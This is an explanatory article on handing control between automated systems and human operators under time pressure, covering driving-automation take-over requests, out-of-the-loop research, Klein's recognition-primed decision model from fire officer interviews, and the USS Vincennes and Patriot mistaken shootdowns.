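# Handing control between autonomous systems and human operators under time pressure

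## What a control hand-off is and why seconds matter

Many machines run themselves most of the time and rely on a person for the rest. A control hand-off is a transfer of control between an autonomous system and a person, in either direction. For example, a car is driving itself along a motorway while its owner answers email. Roadworks have covered the lane markings ahead, and the software can no longer work out the car's position in its lane. A chime and a dashboard message prompt the driver to take the wheel, and the driver has to look up, work out what is wrong and steer.

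Hand-offs also happen in cockpits, power stations and air-defence posts, and most are uneventful. An airline pilot who switches off the autopilot well before landing has been following the flight and has enough time to take over. A hand-off is dangerous when the person has been doing something else, or has only been watching, and has a few seconds to start driving or flying competently again.

### Kinds of hand-off

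The motorway example is a requested take-over. The system detects that it is near a limit and issues a take-over request, a signal that a person must resume control. (UN Regulation 157, an international rule for cars that keep their lane by themselves, calls the signal a "transition demand".)

In a silent loss of automation no useful signal comes. The system stops working, or goes on working badly, and the person has to find out alone. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the case of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. One engine lost power gradually. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not notice the failure until the autopilot stopped coping, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it. (The paper calls this an Air China flight of 1989; the details fit China Airlines Flight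 006, in February 1985, much better.)

An operator can also take control without being asked. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge attributed this to operators wanting to know they could take over if they had to, and to the fact that only watching is boring yet carries a lot of responsibility.

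Control can also move from the person to the machine. Automatic emergency braking does this in ordinary cars by braking when the driver has not reacted to the vehicle in front. The last kind of hand-off returns control to the machine after a person has had it, as when the driver clears the roadworks and presses the button again. This can go wrong even though it looks easy, because people do lose track of which mode a system is in. If the driver doesn't press the button properly and wrongly believes that the car has resumed steering, the result is a silent loss of automation.

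### Supervisors and fallback users

How well a person copes with a hand-off depends a good deal on what the designers asked them to do beforehand. Two roles are common, and they are easy to confuse because in both the person sits in the same seat and does very little.

On the scale of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International, level 2 systems need a supervisor, who must watch the system constantly and step in without a prompt. Level 3 systems need a fallback user, who may do other things, such as read or work, but must respond to a take-over request.

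*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018), by a working group from Europe, North America and Japan, defines terms that help distinguish a supervisor from a fallback user. A driver who controls the car and monitors the driving situation is in the loop. A driver who monitors without controlling is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. A supervisor's job is to stay on the loop. The design allows a fallback user to be out of the loop, and the car need only check that this person is awake and can see, hear or feel the alert.

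Merat and colleagues doubted that the second arrangement would work in practice, because a fallback user may have to keep monitoring anyway to be ready for a request. They wanted more studies of whether people can go directly from being out of the loop to being in it. They also expected many cars to offer several modes, so one driver could change from fallback user to supervisor and back in a single trip.

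The roles also matter legally. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the fallback user's role must be transparent and the same across regulatory frameworks, and that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

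### The sequence, and what the time has to cover

A requested take-over has seven steps. The system detects its limit and signals. The person notices the signal, understands the situation, chooses an action and acts. The person then has to stabilise the vehicle or process, because the first action is rarely enough.

Some invented numbers show how little time there is for these steps. Suppose the car on the motorway is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when it detects the problem and signals the driver, 240 metres before a barrier that closes the lane. The car would reach the barrier in eight seconds, but hard braking from this speed takes about 75 metres. If braking is the only way to avoid a crash, it must begin within the first 165 metres, which the car covers in 5.5 seconds. This is the time budget, the time between the take-over request and the moment when harm can no longer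 be avoided.

Suppose the driver brakes four seconds after the chime. Those four seconds are the take-over time, which runs from the request to the first deliberate control input. The remaining 1.5 seconds are the take-over buffer. A driver who first brakes too gently, or starts to swerve and then changes their mind, uses some of that buffer to make the correction.

If the software spends two more seconds making sure that the markings have gone, the signal comes 60 metres later and the driver has only 3.5 seconds left. The same driver, reacting just as fast, now hits the barrier at nearly 50 km/h. Any delay before the signal reduces the time the person has to respond, and a test that starts timing at the signal will miss that delay.

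When automation drops out without warning, the available time starts running immediately, and all of it can pass before the operator notices. Understanding the situation can also take longer than expected. Experienced people can shorten this step a great deal by recognising a situation as a familiar type and acting on the first workable option, which is the core of the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model. Someone who does not recognise the situation has to reason it out, which is rarely possible in 5.5 seconds.

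Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a process that can fail within a few seconds and without earlier warning, such as a pressurised water reactor, needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators can "buy time" with responses practised until they need no thought, but this requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator and a good understanding of every way the system can fail. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, but the argument applies to cars with little adjustment.

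### Why the person starts at a disadvantage

An idle operator first loses situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the standard definition, from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is in the surroundings, comprehending what it means, and projecting what it will do in the near future. A driver who looks up from a phone perceives some of the surroundings almost at once, but needs longer to reach the third level and judge whether the lorry in the next lane is about to pull out.

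Bainbridge observed that operators in manually controlled plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and partial decisions, which no instrument panel displays. An operator who must take over quickly from automation has to act without these, on minimum information.

Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995. Merat and colleagues credit their study and one by Kaber and Endsley with first formalising the out-of-the-loop idea. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that made or recommended decisions, and the experimenters varied how much control the person kept. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness went together with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.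 Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from active to passive processing, since people who make decisions know more about the situation than people who watch a system make them.

If that is right, designers should leave the person some of the work and need to decide which part. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had thirty students eliminate coloured boxes that moved across a screen towards a deadline, under ten different divisions of labour between student and computer. In some trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each, and the student had to carry on by hand. While the automation worked, students handled more targets when they did the planning and the computer carried out the actions. But taking people out of carrying out the task hurt their recovery when the automation failed,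 so an arrangement that performs best in normal operation can be a poor one during a failure. These were ten-minute trials with students and coloured boxes, in conditions very different from a cockpit, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

Kaber and Endsley measured situation awareness separately from performance by freezing the simulation at random moments and asking the students what was going on. Critics have complained that situation awareness explains nothing, because investigators infer its loss from a bad decision and then blame the decision on that loss. This is a fair criticism of many accident reports, but it applies less to these experiments because they measured awareness independently.

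Bainbridge argued that months of monitoring also turn an experienced operator back into a novice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. An operator who has lost this skill may not be able to tell, on taking over, whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. People mostly take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be better than average at that moment. Bainbridge therefore suggested, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

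Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The usual remedy is an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew had relied on an automatic warning for that mistake and had not checked by hand. The warning did not sound, and only one person on board survived the crash.

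Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, as the 747's autopilot did. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) reviews evidence that people who have drifted out of the loop mostly do not notice, so they do not become more careful. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were when tested. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Both can be true of the same driver, because Autopilot gives drivers more freedom to look around but they do not always use it.

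Endsley sums up three decades of such findings as an "automation conundrum", in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. That is a small number for four decades of flying, and it doesn't show that the automation was a mistake. Good automation improves routine operation but can make rare failures worse. For cars, Merat and colleagues wrote in 2018 that people still commonly suggested "without concrete evidence" that automation harms drivers' responses, and they asked for studies in real traffic.

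Even a person who is watching closely can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Endsley argues that people anchor on a computer's recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, rather than weighing the recommendation as one item among several. Time pressure makes this worse. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research in which time pressure narrows attention to the most conspicuous cues, and warns against both uncritical acceptance and uncritical rejection of a machine's support. In a hand-off, a person with this bias may take over the controls but still accept the machine's mistaken assessment of the situation.

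Three questions matter in any hand-off. Can the person recognise the situation, given what they can perceive and what they have met before? Is there time for every step, including the machine's own detection and the person's corrections? What happens if nobody responds? If no driver takes over, some automated cars carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre by themselves, such as slowing to a stop. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so somebody or something has to keep flying it while the crew work out what has failed.

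## The fireground study: deciding by recognition

The recognition-primed decision (RPD) model came out of interviews with American fire officers in 1985. The US Army paid for the work because it wanted decision aids for its command staffs. The usual theory at the time was that a person making a good decision lists the options, scores each one on everything that matters, such as cost and risk, and picks the one with the best total. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues doubted that anyone could do this at a fire. They expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options, which they considered a radical hypothesis.

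The first fire chief Klein's team met said the interview would be short because he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that it wasn't written down. The story comes from *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, which Klein's own company, ShadowBox Training, published.

### The interviews

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes 29 interviews with 26 officers from seven fire departments. The officers had an average of 23 years of experience, and all had at least 12. Each described an incident that had been unusual or hard to command, usually from the past year. The interviews covered 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

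Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went through them again with the officer, asking at each decision point what the officer had seen and heard, what the aim was, which other options had come to mind and how long the choice took. They also asked where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, developed this kind of interview into a general technique, the critical decision method.

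A decision point was any moment at which the officer could have done something else. Officers usually could not think of an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves. They identified 156 decision points, about five per incident.

### What the officers reported

In 127 of the 156 cases (81%), the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and so knew what to do. In 18 cases (just under 12%), the officer compared options. In the other 11, the situation was unfamiliar and the officer had to devise a response.

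| How the officer decided | Under 1 minute | 1–2 minutes | 2–5 minutes | Over 5 minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation | 114 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 127 |
| Compared options | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Devised a new option | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 122 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 156 |

By the officers' estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute, and many officers said the time was really less than thirty seconds. These times cover only choosing an action, not sizing up the situation, though Klein and colleagues conceded that sizing up the situation was often the most important part of the decision.

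Even the officers who compared options did not fully score them. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He considered what remained of the staircase and a ladder, and chose the ladder because it was safer.

The researchers had also expected officers to reason from particular fires they remembered, but found only three examples. In one, a commander saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered one that had fallen off a roof, and ordered the crowd back. In most cases, the officers had been to so many house fires that their memories had merged into a general pattern, which the researchers called a prototype.

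All nine of the decisions that took more than five minutes came from one unusual fire. In the middle of winter, an oil tank ruptured at a pumping station and caught fire, and companies from six small towns fought it together. The local chiefs were experienced firefighters, but none of the companies' officers had seen anything like it. They argued over what to do for two days and took a third day off to plan. The commander said "our heads were like stone" before they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see at once what was needed. The fire took a week to contain, and they managed it largely because of the consultants.

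### A fire in a clothes chute

An incident from the report's appendix shows how recognition works and how it can mislead. On a snowy evening in December 1981, a caller reported a fire in the basement of an apartment building. The captain who took command arrived about five minutes later and saw a four-storey brick building with no visible smoke or flames. He knew this type of building, so he went round the side to the basement stairs and found the clothes chute on fire. The chute ran to the top floor inside a wooden casing. He could not see how far up the fire had spread, but he had arrived soon after the call, so he judged that it had not got far.

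When a fire is climbing a shaft, firefighters attack it from above. The captain sent in a crew with a hose. He wanted them to start on the second floor but did not say so, and they went to the first. They reported that the fire was already above them. He sent another crew to the second floor, and they reported the same. He then sent another to the third, where they also found fire. About three minutes had passed since he arrived.

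By then he had walked back to the front of the building, where he saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. His priority changed from extinguishing the fire to evacuating the building. He sent a crew to search the fourth floor, called for reinforcements and had them protect the front staircase as the escape route. About twenty people left the building safely, and the firefighters contained the fire in about an hour.

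### The model, step by step

Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, use this fire to explain what a person gets from recognising a situation. The captain took it for a fire just starting to climb a shaft. That gave him four things at once: the cues that mattered, above all how far up the fire had got; a reasonable goal, to put the fire out before it spread; an expectancy, that his crews could get above the fire in time; and a typical action, to send hoses to the lower floors.

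The next step depends on how clear the situation is and how much time there is. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes three variants of the model.

In a simple match, the person recognises the situation and carries out the typical action. Klein thinks this is probably the most common case. The captain's first order was a simple match. He could have attacked the fire from the basement or evacuated the building straight away, but he considered neither.

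Diagnosis is needed when the situation is unclear from the start or when something unexpected happens. The person then tries to build a story that accounts for all the evidence, and if several stories are possible, picks the most plausible. The captain's expectancy failed as soon as the first crew found the fire above them, but he still assumed that he had the right kind of fire and only the wrong floor, and moved the attack up a floor at a time. He started again only when flames appeared at the front. He then pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute to the fourth floor, hit the ceiling and spread along the corridor towards the street. This story gave him a different type of situation, with a new goal and new cues, in which people's lives depended on the front staircase that had not mattered before.

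The remaining variant is evaluation by mental simulation. The person recognises the situation but is not sure that the typical action will work here, so they imagine carrying it out. If it works, they do it. If they find a flaw, they try to repair it, and if they can't, they try the next most typical action. The captain now needed hoses at the front of the building. His crews had theirs at the back, full of water, and he realised that dragging them round would take longer than getting fresh crews to the scene, so he gave the front to the reinforcements. One could also describe this as comparing two options, so a researcher who has to put each decision in a single category will sometimes have to choose arbitrarily.

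A rescue from a motorway sign is a cleaner example. A semi-conscious woman was lying face down across the metal bars that held up the sign, and two firefighters had climbed out to hold her. The lieutenant first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens at the front, and when he imagined turning her over he saw that it would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second type of strap for the same reason. He tried to think of another way to use the strap but found nothing simple enough to explain to the crew. Finally he thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It could go on from behind and had a single buckle, so he called for it. He did all this within a minute of arriving.

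The lieutenant never compared two of these options with each other. He took the first one that seemed good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. But the belt he chose fits a firefighter in a heavy coat, and the woman slipped straight through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder just below caught her. The lieutenant later realised that he should have tied a rope to her wrists, which had never occurred to him. People can use mental simulation to test only the options that come to mind, and they find only the problems they think to look for.

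### How far to trust the interviews

These findings rest on what officers said afterwards, and four of the incidents were more than five years old. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe their own mental processes and give plausible explanations instead. An officer who says that no alternative crossed his mind may have forgotten one, or may have weighed one without noticing.

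Klein and colleagues took several precautions. They asked what an officer had been seeing, hearing and thinking at the moment of a decision, because simply asking why he had done something invites a theory. They first looked for evidence that the officer had followed a rule or compared options, and considered other explanations only when they found neither. They taped the interviews, and other members of the team read and questioned every account. They did not formally measure whether two people would code the same decision in the same way. The best reason to believe the main result is that the researchers had expected officers to compare options, so officers trying to please them would have reported comparisons.

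Details can still change between tellings, and the report gives two versions of one escape. An officer was fighting what looked like an ordinary house fire, but the room was too hot and too quiet, and the water was having no effect. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. In the main text, the crew leave and the floor collapses within a minute. In the appendix, the officer is still inside because he thinks one of his men is missing, and he jumps from a window as the floor of the next room gives way. The cues are the same in both versions, and in both the real fire was in the basement below. The officer credited a "sixth sense". The researchers thought he had noticed a mismatch, since a fire that size should have been noisier and should have cooled when he put water on it.

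The study also does not show that recognition leads to good decisions, because the researchers set out to learn how commanders decide and did not grade the decisions. The 81% depends on what counts as a decision. Including more minor moments, when no experienced officer would have hesitated, raises the share of decisions attributed to recognition. Klein and colleagues offered the model as a hypothesis and said the interviews were not firm evidence for it.

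### Testing the model

A follow-up study compared 48 less routine decisions by expert commanders with 33 by novices. According to a table in the 1993 book, the experts used recognition for 58% of their decisions and the novices for 46%. The difference fits the model, but with so few decisions it could easily be chance. The experts' 58% is more useful, because it is well below the 81% in the original study and shows that even experts compared options fairly often on hard decisions. The coding may exaggerate this a little, because the researchers counted a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options.

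In the same table, design engineers used recognition for 60% of their difficult decisions although they were under no time pressure, so people do not rely on recognition only when they are rushed. Klein reports that naval officers in air-defence incidents compared options less than 5% of the time. Klein (2008) recalls that other researchers, working separately in the 1980s, had also concluded that people were not generating and comparing options.

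Most of this evidence comes from Klein's own circle and from people's memories. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, largely avoided both problems. They put head-mounted cameras on 23 British incident commanders and recorded 33 real incidents. Two researchers, both serving fire officers, coded the footage by whether the commander was assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. The commanders watched the footage within a day and explained what they had been thinking. They had mostly gone straight from assessing to acting, whether or not time was short, although official British guidance assumed that commanders plan before they act.

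This is good support for the simple match but weaker support for mental simulation, because Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found little sign that commanders were thinking ahead about the consequences of their actions. Some of that thinking may be too quick to show up on film or in a commentary, or people who recognise a situation may often skip the check. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey went on to test training meant to make commanders plan explicitly, partly so that they could communicate better at the scene.

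The model also depends on the first option being good, since a person who acts on it will never consider the others. This is hard to test at a fire, where nobody can go back and try the alternatives. It is easier to test in chess, because strong players can grade every legal move in a position. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) found that the first moves players thought of were much better than randomly chosen legal moves.

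Evidence that a chess player's first idea is better than their later ones is mixed. In 2022, Medvegy and colleagues studied 34 players, some of them grandmasters, and found that their moves got worse from the first to the second to the third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 generally weaker players. They gave each player 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add others and four minutes to settle on the best. The first move was not significantly better than the rest, and players stuck with it in only 37% of cases. Raab and colleagues conclude that going with the first idea becomes reliable only at a high level of expertise.

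This does not refute the RPD model, which requires only that the first option be workable. But many of these players were serious competitors rated far above casual players. If their first ideas had no clear advantage, it would be optimistic to expect an ordinary driver's first idea in an emergency to have one.

### When recognition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for documenting the errors of intuition, spent several years working out with Klein where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that cues indicate what is happening or will happen next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

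Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. In one of the 1985 incidents, a commander aimed hoses at a fire in a plastics factory and waited for the smoke to turn white, which it should do within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the source. The smoke stayed dark, so he knew the main fire was somewhere else. An officer who gets feedback like that at every fire will learn from it. Nursing can meet the conditions too. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* recounts research on experienced nurses who spotted infections in infants before blood tests detected them, partly from cues that were not yet in the nursing literature.

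Picking individual shares is a standard counterexample, because the public information that investors study does very little to predict which shares will do well. People can pick shares for decades and grow more confident without getting any better. Kahneman and Klein therefore warned against using confidence as a guide, since people can feel equally certain of a judgment whether or not they have had anything reliable to learn from.

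### What the model predicts for hand-offs

No machine handed anything over to the fire officers, so most of what the model implies for hand-offs is inference.

The person taking over needs valid cues and has to be able to perceive them. Fire commanders could see the colour of the smoke and feel the roof under their boots. A driver may get only a chime, which can mean many things. Klein and colleagues predicted that decision aids offering a choice of options would go unused under time pressure or make performance worse, while aids that helped people understand the situation would improve it. If the same holds for take-over requests, a display that shows the driver the blocked lane should work better than one that lists possible manoeuvres.

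The person also needs correct expectations. The fire officers began to form theirs on the way to the scene. One captain, driving to a house fire late at night, already pictured barred doors and windows because he knew the neighbourhood. A driver who has been answering email has no such time to prepare and expects the car to keep working as it has for the past hour, which is wrong at the moment of a hand-off. Even a vague early warning of a possible hand-off should therefore help, because it gives the driver time to replace that expectation.

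Experience helps only if it comes from the right type of situation. The chiefs at the pumping station had fought plenty of fires, but that experience did not help them. Twenty years of ordinary driving may not include even one case of a car losing track of its lane. Hand-offs also do badly on Kahneman and Klein's second condition, because they are rare and become rarer as the automation improves, so few people get enough of them to learn from. This is close to Bainbridge's irony about training, and it suggests that simulator practice should concentrate on what each kind of failure looks and feels like from the operator's seat.

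Recognition needs enough time for at least a simple match. The fireground figure of "under a minute" is a long time in a car, and it does not include sizing up the situation. The chess players had 15 seconds for a first move, while the driver in the motorway example had 5.5 seconds for everything, including noticing the chime. None of these studies shows that recognition works in so little time, so they could not have supported Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would recognise a fault in four seconds. Such a short time also leaves no room for diagnosis or mental simulation, so the outcome depends on the operator's first reading of the situation being right.

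The main danger is therefore a match that comes easily and is wrong. People who do not recognise a situation know that they don't, and may slow down or ask for help, but people who match it to the wrong type feel just as sure as those who get it right. Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021) point out in *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, a review for the US Army, that expectations also steer attention, so a person with the wrong picture will tend to look for information in the wrong places. The captain at the clothes chute got three reports that did not fit his first reading before he gave it up, and he had several minutes and reinforcements on the way. A driver who misreads a hand-off may have no time to discover the mistake.

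A test that measures only take-over time will miss this kind of failure, because a driver who instantly misidentifies the problem and swerves will get a better time than one who looks for another second and then brakes.

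## Air defence: two mistaken shootdowns and the decision aids that followed

An air-defence crew must identify an approaching object before it gets close enough to do harm, often with little more than a symbol and some numbers on a screen to go on. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner with 290 people on board. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. The Vincennes crew misjudged the airliner even though their computer had the right data. In Iraq the computer was wrong, and nobody overruled it in time.

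### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis could measure an aircraft's position, height and speed very accurately, but it could not determine what type of aircraft it was, so the crew had to work that out.

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes. Distances are in nautical miles.

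| Time (GMT) | The airliner, from the ship's own data | What the people did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing guidance required for anything coming from Iran |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship began radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 fighter |
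| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told the regional commander that it would fire at 20 miles; the commander agreed but wanted warnings first |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, then 14; 11,230 feet, then 12,000 | A petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending; the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
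| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

People controlled every step. The captain, Will Rogers, made the final decision, but he was mostly watching the gunboats and left the aircraft to a trusted air-warfare officer, who relied on what the petty officers called out. The ship detected the aircraft more than three minutes before Rogers first heard of it, and he decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after that. Nearly half of the time between detection and decision had therefore passed before he knew about the aircraft. The ship's defences became less effective inside ten miles, which limited how long he could wait.

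The F-14 report came from a misread transponder signal. A transponder answers an electronic query with a code that helps others identify the aircraft. The airliner was sending only a type of code that any aircraft can use, but the supervisor's console briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the runway, and for almost ninety seconds the equipment kept picking up signals from the area around the airfield while the airliner flew away. The investigators thought the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground.

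According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline timetable to see whether the aircraft could be an airliner, but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Soon afterwards one of the ship's guns jammed. Rogers ordered a hard turn to bring the other gun to bear, and loose equipment flew across the room.

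Aegis would not launch until an officer had authorised it by pressing a sequence of buttons. The officer, who was new to the post, kept pressing the wrong one, while a colleague pressed another button more than twenty times to request radar guidance for the missiles. Nobody used the delay to check the aircraft again, and the officer found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

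### The descent that never happened

The airliner climbed the whole way, and the ship's own radio warnings gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Yet in the last half-minute or so before the decision, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The petty officer who made most of these reports was using every gap on the internal voice circuit to remind the officers of the aircraft, and was eventually shouting. The air-warfare officer had the true altitude on a screen within reach but did not check it.

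Navy medical experts offered "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that the petty officer became sure a fighter was attacking and then unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The investigators also suggested a simpler mistake. He may have read out the falling range, which others took for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two numbers himself.

A crew member may also have looked up the airliner by an old track number and read the speed of a different aircraft. The Vincennes had first given the airliner the number 4474, then switched to another number when a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, reported the same aircraft. A few minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a friendly military jet more than a hundred miles away. One Vincennes operator called up that track for five seconds. The jet was flying at 448 knots, and crew members later remembered the supposed F-14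 at 445 or 450, although the airliner never went much above 380. The investigators ruled out a fault in which the data link gave two aircraft one number at the same time, but that would not rule out a person using an old number.

The crew's memories cannot settle this. Several recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at about the time of the launch, but the falling airliner passed through roughly that height half a minute after the missile hit it.

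The displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. Each console showed altitude as a number, without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember the previous reading and compare.

### Why the crew did not correct the match

In terms of the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, the Vincennes crew already had a familiar type of situation in mind before the airliner took off. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. The crew also knew about the USS Stark, a frigate that an Iraqi jet had hit by mistake the year before.

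The cues then seemed to fit a hostile aircraft, since it came from a military airfield during a gunfight, flew straight at the ship and ignored warnings. But nearly all of this was also true of an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The aircraft's silence was weak evidence of hostility. The investigators thought that its pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the emergency frequency, and some of the warnings went out on a military frequency and were addressed to an "Iranian F-14".

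Several expectancies failed. An attacking fighter would normally use its radar, and the ship detected none. Rogers held fire at 20 miles for this reason, as a careful decision-maker should under the RPD model. But he knew that an F-14 can also approach with its radar off, so the missing signal did not rule out an attack. The military transponder code appeared only once. One officer jumped up and called out that this might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The aircraft's steady climb was the clearest evidence against an attack, but by the time it mattered most, Rogers was hearing that the aircraft was descending.

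The commander of the Sides was looking at the same aircraft and judged it harmless. It would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, and he considered the F-14 a poor weapon against ships. Two of his crew had read its transponder and taken it for a flight carrying pilgrims. The Sides was 18 miles away and not in a gun battle, so its commander had an easier job, but the comparison shows that the available data supported a different reading.

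Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display alone would not have prevented the shootdown.

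The US military investigated itself and put much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, which the published findings had not disclosed. The data tapes are better evidence than the inquiry's verdicts on fault. The investigators conceded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone.

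### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Unlike Aegis in 1988, it classified what its radar detected and showed the crew the result as a symbol. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes an accident in which the classification was wrong.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, and nothing in the cockpit showed it. As the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that a missile was coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. They had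 about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The Patriot crew still controlled the launch, but the computer had already done most of the identification. Its criteria had to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The Vincennes crew had to work out the type of aircraft from numbers, whereas the Patriot crew was given a type by the computer. The Patriot crew had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

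In RPD terms, the crew recognised the symbol and took the typical action. The missing transponder reply seemed to confirm that the target was a missile, but an aeroplane with a broken transponder does not reply either. A missile aimed at the battery would have kept coming. The Tornado was heading for an airfield, and the board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. This failed expectancy would have exposed the error, but the crew fired before they could see it. Waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

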